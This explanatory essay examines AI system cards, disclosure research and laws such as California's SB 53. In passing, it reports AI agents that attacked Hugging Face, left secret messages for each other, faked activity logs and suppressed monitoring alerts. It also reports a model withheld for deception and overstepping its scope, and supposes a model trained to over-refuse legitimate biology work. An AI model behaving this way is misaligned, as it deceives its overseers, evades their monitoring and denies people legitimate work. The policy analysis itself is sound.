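| The public | Whether to rely on the model for health advice, or let a child use it | Health, made-up answers, users under 18 | Few people would look in a technical report |
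| Journalists | What to report and what to ask the company | Deception, findings from outside testers | Little time to read a long document |
| Researchers | Which results to repeat and which problems to study | How well people can monitor the model's reasoning | Missing details about how the company ran its tests |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate or ask for more | Dangerous capabilities, use inside the company | The company sets its own thresholds |
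| Rival developers | Whether to look for the same fault in their own models | Unintended communication between agents | Too little detail to copy a solution |

Some of the people a model affects are not its customers. A job applicant has no say in which model an employer uses to sort applications, and could use the model's card only to support a complaint or a campaign.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should first decide who a report is for. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose, and the organisation is a client of Allison-Hope's. They want AI companies to adopt the idea of material information from financial reporting. A fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Investors need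 to know about financial risks and who on the board is responsible for them, while campaigners need to know how a product affects people. A benchmark score may help a customer or a researcher but probably means little to an investor.

One report therefore cannot serve everybody. But a company that wrote several would still decide what was material to each audience, and would have more chances to show each audience what it would like to see. Allison-Hope and Wallace also recommend standard formats and a regular schedule, which would make such tailoring harder.

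### What lawyers and campaigners could use

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, asked 19 outsiders what they thought of such documents. Six worked in law or regulation and 13 for civil society organisations, and all but three were in the United States. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, the participants described their ideal document, then read a real one, such as a Google model card or a Microsoft Transparency Note, and discussed their reactions.

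The participants thought the documents were worth having. One was glad that a model card addressed some of the errors that Buolamwini and others had found in face recognition. Another liked that Meta's system card for the Instagram feed gave an example of the rules that select posts. But this participant suspected that Meta had picked a harmless example, and wanted the full list to work out which groups each rule might hurt.

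Participants found other information hard to use because it described the model and not what people would do with it. The participant who welcomed the face recognition results added that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Several wanted to know about decisions behind the technology, such as who defined the problem it was meant to solve and how much the company paid the people who labelled its data. Readers can't tell from a 95% accuracy figure whether anybody asked if the product should exist.

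Participants also worried about which models companies chose to document. A company has good reason to publish a card for a polished, low-risk model and not for a troubled one, where outside criticism would help most. Its lawyers may advise against describing a harm, because the description would prove that the company knew about it. Some participants thought that listing a product's limitations and telling people to choose wisely shifted responsibility to users. One who read the Transparency Note for a program that detects emotion in text thought the limitations were so serious that disclosing them was not enough.

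One researcher, whose job was to care about such things, admitted to looking at a disclosed harm and "not caring about it because it's there". This is only one person's remark, but it is close to the pacifying effect that Power described.

The sample probably leaves out the harshest critics, because Kawakami and colleagues did the study at Microsoft and some of the people they approached refused on principle to take part in industry-funded research. The documents in the study were also much shorter than today's system cards, which cover dangerous uses in far more detail. Most of the complaints still apply, however, since a card with 200 pages of tests may not explain why the company wanted to build the model.

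### Comparing one card with another

A customer choosing between two models needs to compare their cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to make this easier by fitting the most useful facts about each new model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The 22 model and system cards they collected total about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

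The documents were long and also hard to compare. Some developers wrote mainly about what their models could do, and others about safety. Two companies could report results on the same benchmark but use different versions of it, give their models different tools, or let them reason for different lengths of time. On several familiar benchmarks, the best models all scored near the maximum, so small differences meant little. Harder benchmarks solve that problem but prevent comparisons with older models.

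Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a more systematic remedy, an online tool that gathers published results from many sources, works out which ones refer to the same model and test, and marks what is missing. For example, if a company reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the tool can identify the figure as accuracy on one part of one version of that benchmark. It also shows whether there is enough information to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other scores are comparable.

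The tool has two modes. One shows researchers exactly which settings are missing, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. The other gives officials a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both modes use the same records, so the simpler version does not depend on a company's summary of itself.

Reuel and colleagues used the tool to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of them lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers had supplied none.

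For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation. But a customer should not put much weight on a gap of a few points between two developers' scores.

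Evaluation Cards can reveal that a setting is missing but cannot supply it. They cover benchmark scores, not a developer's overall verdicts, so they would not help an official decide whether Anthropic or METR was right about automated research. The officials and policy specialists the team interviewed were enthusiastic, mainly because the tool would save them time, but nobody has yet shown that it leads them to better decisions.

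### How disclosure is supposed to work

Governments have long required companies to publish facts about their products in the hope that buyers will reward the better ones. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed 18 such policies in the United States and elsewhere and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

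*Targeting Transparency* (2013), by the same three researchers, explains why. A successful policy has to complete what they call an action cycle. When a restaurant prints calories on its menu, customers must notice the numbers, understand them and order something different. The restaurant must then notice the change and respond by making healthier food. If any step fails, people eat as they did before, despite the extra information on the menu.

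The cycle is hard to complete for AI. Suppose a bad safety result would worry 40% of a developer's customers, but only 10% of customers hear about it, and half of those who are worried can easily switch to another model. The developer loses 2% of its customers (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5) and may well attribute the loss to its prices.

There are two ways around this problem. The first is for somebody else to read the document and explain it. Mowshowitz does this for system cards. His review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) appeared four days after OpenAI released the models, while he was on holiday, and he skipped whatever looked as he expected. Such reviews are valuable, but readers who rely on them depend on one blogger's stamina and judgment about what matters. Weil and colleagues warn that intermediaries may have different priorities from the people they speak for.

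Second, managers may act before anyone complains. After a law required chemical companies to disclose their toxic pollution, some reduced it before the public or the press reacted. Water suppliers did something similar when they had to report contaminants. In these cases, disclosure worked even though the first people to respond to the reports were those who had to write them.

Weil and colleagues also say that disclosure suits risks that people can measure in an agreed way and explain clearly. They say a ban may be better where disclosure would leave some people exposed to an unacceptable danger, as with mercury in food. By that standard, disclosure should work much better for a model's tendency to make things up than for the risk that it will help someone build a weapon. Customers suffer directly from false answers and can test for them. The victims of a weapon would mostly be other people,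 so even a well-informed customer might buy the more dangerous model because it wrote better code.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

The most famous success for disclosure is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving every restaurant a grade after its inspection: A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored lower got a card showing the number. Some cities in the county made restaurants display their grades immediately, while others at first let owners decide.

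*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection records and confidential tax data to track 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

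Scores rose almost as much, by 3.25 points, where display was voluntary. This fits the economic argument for voluntary disclosure, but the restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory display, which most cities introduced within the year. Jin and Leslie warned against reading too much into the result. Restaurant owners also had no control over the grade's format or the inspection behind it, whereas AI developers control much of the format of their documentation and the testing behind it.

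The study became influential. *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, opens with the Los Angeles grades. Nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the study appeared. Participants cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

However, that fall probably had another cause. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and cases were already falling before grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had escaped the outbreak, so the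 end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades.

Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades. Its rate of reported salmonella fell 57% between 1995 and 1999, from 25.5 to 11.0 cases per 100,000 people. The rate in Los Angeles fell 50%, from 23.6 to 11.8. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same apparent effect.

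In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) said that illness in Los Angeles had still fallen sharply relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it would be odd if the grades had helped more in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

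Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding still suggests that diners respond to a simple grade in a window. The finding on scores is now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run at Harvard, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

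Where people see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* examines Yelp's decision to show hygiene scores that San Francisco had already published. After Yelp added the scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another. Since the scores were already public, the change came from showing them to people who were about to choose a restaurant. The equivalent for AI might be a warning on the screen where a company selects a model, instead of a paragraph deep in a system card.

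### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, and two years later it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often knew things about a patient that were not in the records.

An example shows what a surgeon could gain from that knowledge. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people, of whom 90 have a 2% risk of dying and ten have a 20% risk. On average, 3.8% of them die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the rate falls to 2%. The published figure has almost halved, although no operation is safer and ten people have lost their chance of surgery.

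Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, investigated whether this had happened. They used records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. Earlier researchers had studied patients who had the operation and found that fewer of them died. Dranove and colleagues also studied everyone admitted with a heart attack. Hospitals cannot easily turn away such emergencies, so this group included patients whom surgeons had declined to operate on.

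The report cards made sicker heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. But surgeons also shifted towards healthier patients, who accounted for the whole increase in bypass operations. In a survey, 63% of surgeons admitted that they now accepted only healthier candidates. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4%. Among those who had already been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

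Disclosure changed behaviour here, and the published figures were accurate, but surgeons could improve their figures without improving their work. AI developers could similarly drop the tests on which their models do badly, or train a model to refuse so much work in biology that it looked safe but was useless to vaccine researchers. Readers therefore need to know which tests a company has stopped using and which legitimate requests its models refuse, much as Dranove and colleagues needed to know about the patients who never had surgery.

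### What published results have changed in AI

The outcry over the hidden limits on Fable 5 is the best example of a system card changing a product, and it quickly completed the whole action cycle. OpenAI's post about the Hugging Face attack also prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own records. In both cases, the readers who mattered were specialists with a direct interest in the subject.

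Evidence about purchases is weaker. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model its most aligned and told customers that they could delegate work to it with greater confidence. As evidence, it cited a test it had built after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra always stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI evidently thinks that some customers care about such results, just as Los Angeles restaurants thought diners cared about an A in the window. But OpenAI marked its own test, whereas the county graded the restaurants. Jin and Leslie used tax records to measure how the grades affected restaurants' sales, but nobody seems to have measured whether a bad result in a system card reduces a developer's sales.

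The restaurant study shows that a published finding can spread a policy around the world and still be wrong. A striking figure in a system card could influence lawmakers in the same way, long before anyone has repeated the test.

Outside testers have prompted a developer to change a model before publishing anything. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the organisation access on 26 October. SecureBio found that an early version, with the filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Versions with all their safeguards refused throughout, so customers might never have noticed the fault. SecureBio told OpenAI privately on 30 October, and OpenAI responded with a version that refused every such request. The model came out on 17 November, and SecureBio's summary, published on 2 December, let others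 learn of the problem.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI's decision to give up a valuable product because of its own tests is much better evidence that it takes those tests seriously than any statement in a system card.

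Publication played no direct part in the decision. OpenAI had not issued a card for the model, and confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it that day. No customer, regulator or journalist had seen the results and objected to them.

The prospect of publication may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1, as it influenced the chemical companies that cleaned up before anyone complained. To release the model, OpenAI would normally have had to issue a card, and the card for GPT-6 Astra already had sections on deceiving users and obeying restrictions. Mowshowitz and others would have compared the two, and a worse result would have been embarrassing less than two months after OpenAI had advertised the earlier model as its most aligned. But the company had plenty of other reasons to hold the model back. Its models had attacked another company's systems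 that summer, and a deceptive agent could do expensive damage to customers whether or not a card had disclosed the problem.

How OpenAI's own staff used the model could help separate these explanations. A company that feared only a bad card could cancel the release and keep using the model internally, where it would not need to publish one, whereas a company worried about the behaviour itself would restrict internal use too. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe for internal use as well as for customers, which points to the second explanation, but outsiders would need records of how staff used GPT-6.1 to confirm it.

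The case also confirms what Kawakami and colleagues' participants feared about which models developers choose to document. Developers usually write a system card for a release, so the public gets hundreds of pages on models that passed testing and may get only a few sentences on one that failed. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, when it released the successor to the unreleased GPT-6.1. Yet researchers could learn a great deal from a full card for GPT-6.1, including which tests caught the deception, which ones missed it, and whether the model would have passed another developer's tests.

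## What legal duties to publish add

California law did not require OpenAI to publish a card for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the duty begins only when a developer deploys a model. Lawmakers could extend that duty, and people who blame the gaps on documentation being voluntary expect laws like this to help. Power's argument gives a reason to doubt that, because if the weakness is that developers write the documents about themselves, a law requiring the documents may only give official backing to the same ritual.

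### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, which build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk and its use of outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it need not list every promise it has altered.

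A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. Most of the contents are basic, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the duty. Anthropic's September card goes far beyond these requirements, so the rule matters most for companies that would otherwise publish late or not at all.

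Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These duties make it harder to delete an awkward passage without telling anyone. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and the duty to describe redactions doesn't cover findings left out of a summary.

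SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption would probably cover Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", which matched the company's central estimate. Vaguer claims carry even less legal risk because nobody can prove them false.

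*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue for them. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. A California Assembly analysis records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and made assessments of internally used models confidential. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for those protections and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. Staff and contractors are most likely to know that a published claim is untrue, so these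 changes also weaken the ban on false statements.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

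The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must publish a summary of their training data, one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they should write a safety framework and a report on each model and send both to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public gets summaries at most. They should also use outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

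| | Who writes | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The developer | The attorney general can sue; the law requires no audit | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | The developer | A new state office and the attorney general; the law requires no audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **EU** | The developer | The AI Office can demand information and test models; the code adds outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |

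Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in the second column, because of its auditors. Developers do the writing everywhere.

A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could owe the EU $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for one violation. However, the EU penalty in the table is for giving false information to the Commission's officials, and most readers will never see the documents those officials receive.

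### Trust but verify

Supporters of these laws have a good reason for leaving so much to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, argues that lawmakers who act early may write a bad rule into law, while those who wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

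Rapid changes in testing support this argument. Developers replace their tests within months, so a law that named a particular virology test and pass mark might soon require companies to publish a meaningless score.

Verification is the less developed half of the scheme. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists these summaries and incident reports as confidential submissions. From 2027 the office will publish annual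 reports on incidents, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the information will be anonymised and aggregated. Officials may therefore learn something that the public cannot, but a summary written by the developer gives them little means of checking its claims.

The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives these summaries, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A fourth contributor works for the evaluator Transluce. Their experience is useful, but several now work for organisations with a stake in how California carries out the law.

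### The first alleged breach

The first accusation of breaking the law came within six weeks. In February, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for safeguards against models that deceive people, hide their abilities or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI violated the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

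OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. As Nolan reports, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

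OpenAI had written the rule, tested the model against it and, after a complaint, explained what the rule meant. Under SB 53, the complaint could allege a broken law rather than just a broken promise, but the law did not provide a quick or public way to settle who was right. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law required so little, only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

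### An attack that the law did not cover

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face attack. At a later hearing, on 10 August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the reporting duty arguably did not apply. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, using four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

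Arnold and Llerena thought the test condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had been testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, not whether they would escape. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the models had tried to hide what they did. The increase in catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish, because the attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

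The evidence of deception came out after the state had announced its view of the threshold. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had agreed to their investigation voluntarily and limited its scope, for instance by excluding the effectiveness of its own safeguards. As Arnold and Llerena point out, reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require a report only once somebody has it. Even when a report is required, it need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

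SB 53 also did not force OpenAI to explain how its own framework applied to the attack. Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached the framework's highest danger threshold for cybersecurity, as two critics believed, and the company did not answer directly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for stronger rules after the attack.

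### California sues OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had another route. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and alleges that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann does not mention a claim under SB 53.

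Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its "lack of transparency" conceals how far it broke the law. OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

The case suggests that voluntary and compulsory documentation are less distinct than they look, because a general law against deceptive business practices can apply to a false claim even if no AI law required the company to make it. It also shows that a company's candour can be used against it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A competitor's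 lawyers might conclude that their client should disclose less. A duty to report such findings would remove that choice, but SB 53's duty to report incidents is too narrow to do so reliably.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Laws on training data have run into similar problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's rules and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of the data behind their generative AI systems. The paper identifies three mistaken assumptions, each of which hides a gap.

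Lawmakers assume that the disclosure they require will serve their goal, and Shen and colleagues call it a specification gap when it doesn't. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their data includes personal information. That general statement won't tell someone whether a company trained a model on her blog, because she would need to be able to ask about that blog specifically.

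A legal duty to publish does not ensure accurate disclosures unless it is enforced. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's description of its training data by prompting the model, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. The model's answers also wouldn't show whether people had consented to the use of their data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AB 2013 does not specify how detailed a summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. When the institute examined the law, the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun to enforce it, and xAI was already challenging it in court, arguing that it would take the company's trade secrets without compensation.

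The last assumption is that companies that comply will also behave better. A developer could describe its data accurately and go on collecting it as before. Shen and colleagues call this an outcome gap. Fung, Graham and Weil found the same weakness in older disclosure policies.

SB 53 also has the first two gaps. Its definition of an incident did not cover the kind of event lawmakers most wanted to hear about, and the chair of the responsible committee could not tell whether companies were complying. It is too early to measure the third gap, partly because developers were already publishing system cards and changing their models before the law existed.

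### What happened to New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced a stronger requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

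Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision and gives employers wide discretion to decide whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds nothing on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or exempt from it.

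Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them. The economic model of disclosure predicts the second possibility, because an employer that withholds a bad result looks the same to outsiders as one that has nothing to report.

The law's requirement for an independent auditor did not solve this either. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective auditing regime. The law left important terms unclear, including who counted as independent, so auditors, employers and the companies selling the tools had to work out for themselves much of what it meant in practice.

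In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls did not reach the right department. The auditors also found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies that the department had examined, where the department had found one case.

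If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about 6% of them. At that rate, a developer that broke SB 53 once would face an expected fine of at most $59,000 (1/17 of $1 million). This is only an illustration, since California's attorney general may be far more vigilant. Large AI developers are also few and famous, so people would notice a missing system card much faster than a missing audit at one of thousands of employers. But developers have similar freedom to decide whether an event counts as an incident or whether a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders may not know there was anything to decide.

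### Which weaknesses a law can fix

Legal duties work best against developers' failure to publish. A company that prefers not to publish a framework or a risk assessment now has to, and it can't wait until months after a release. Lying outright about catastrophic risk has also become riskier for developers, at least if an employee or investigator can expose the lie. Both changes help readers of the less open developers' documents, and Power's argument gives no good reason to dismiss these gains.

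A law like SB 53 does much less to limit the developer's control over its own assessment. After the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI could interpret its own framework just as it could have under a voluntary system, and Anthropic would still be free to state a doubtful estimate confidently. So of the two suspected weaknesses, the developer's authorship of its own assessment is the more serious. The failure of Local Law 144 shows that having an outsider run the test is not enough if the company can decide whether the law applies and hardly anybody checks.

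Power predicted that officials would respond to failure by adding checks without asking whether checks could have caught the problem. California has added some. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. It also sets out recommendations from November that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards, and that developers should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

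These recommendations fit Power's prediction less well than the earlier laws do. Independent testing during development would at least cover unreleased models like the one that helped attack Hugging Face, and under state standards developers would have less say over what counts as dangerous. The state would then have to decide how much danger is acceptable, without an agreed way to measure it.

Illinois will face a narrower version of this problem when its audits begin in 2028. If auditors check only that a developer followed its own framework, the audits will be what Power called the control of control, and a company with weak thresholds could pass every year. The audits would be much more useful if auditors could also report when thresholds were too weak.
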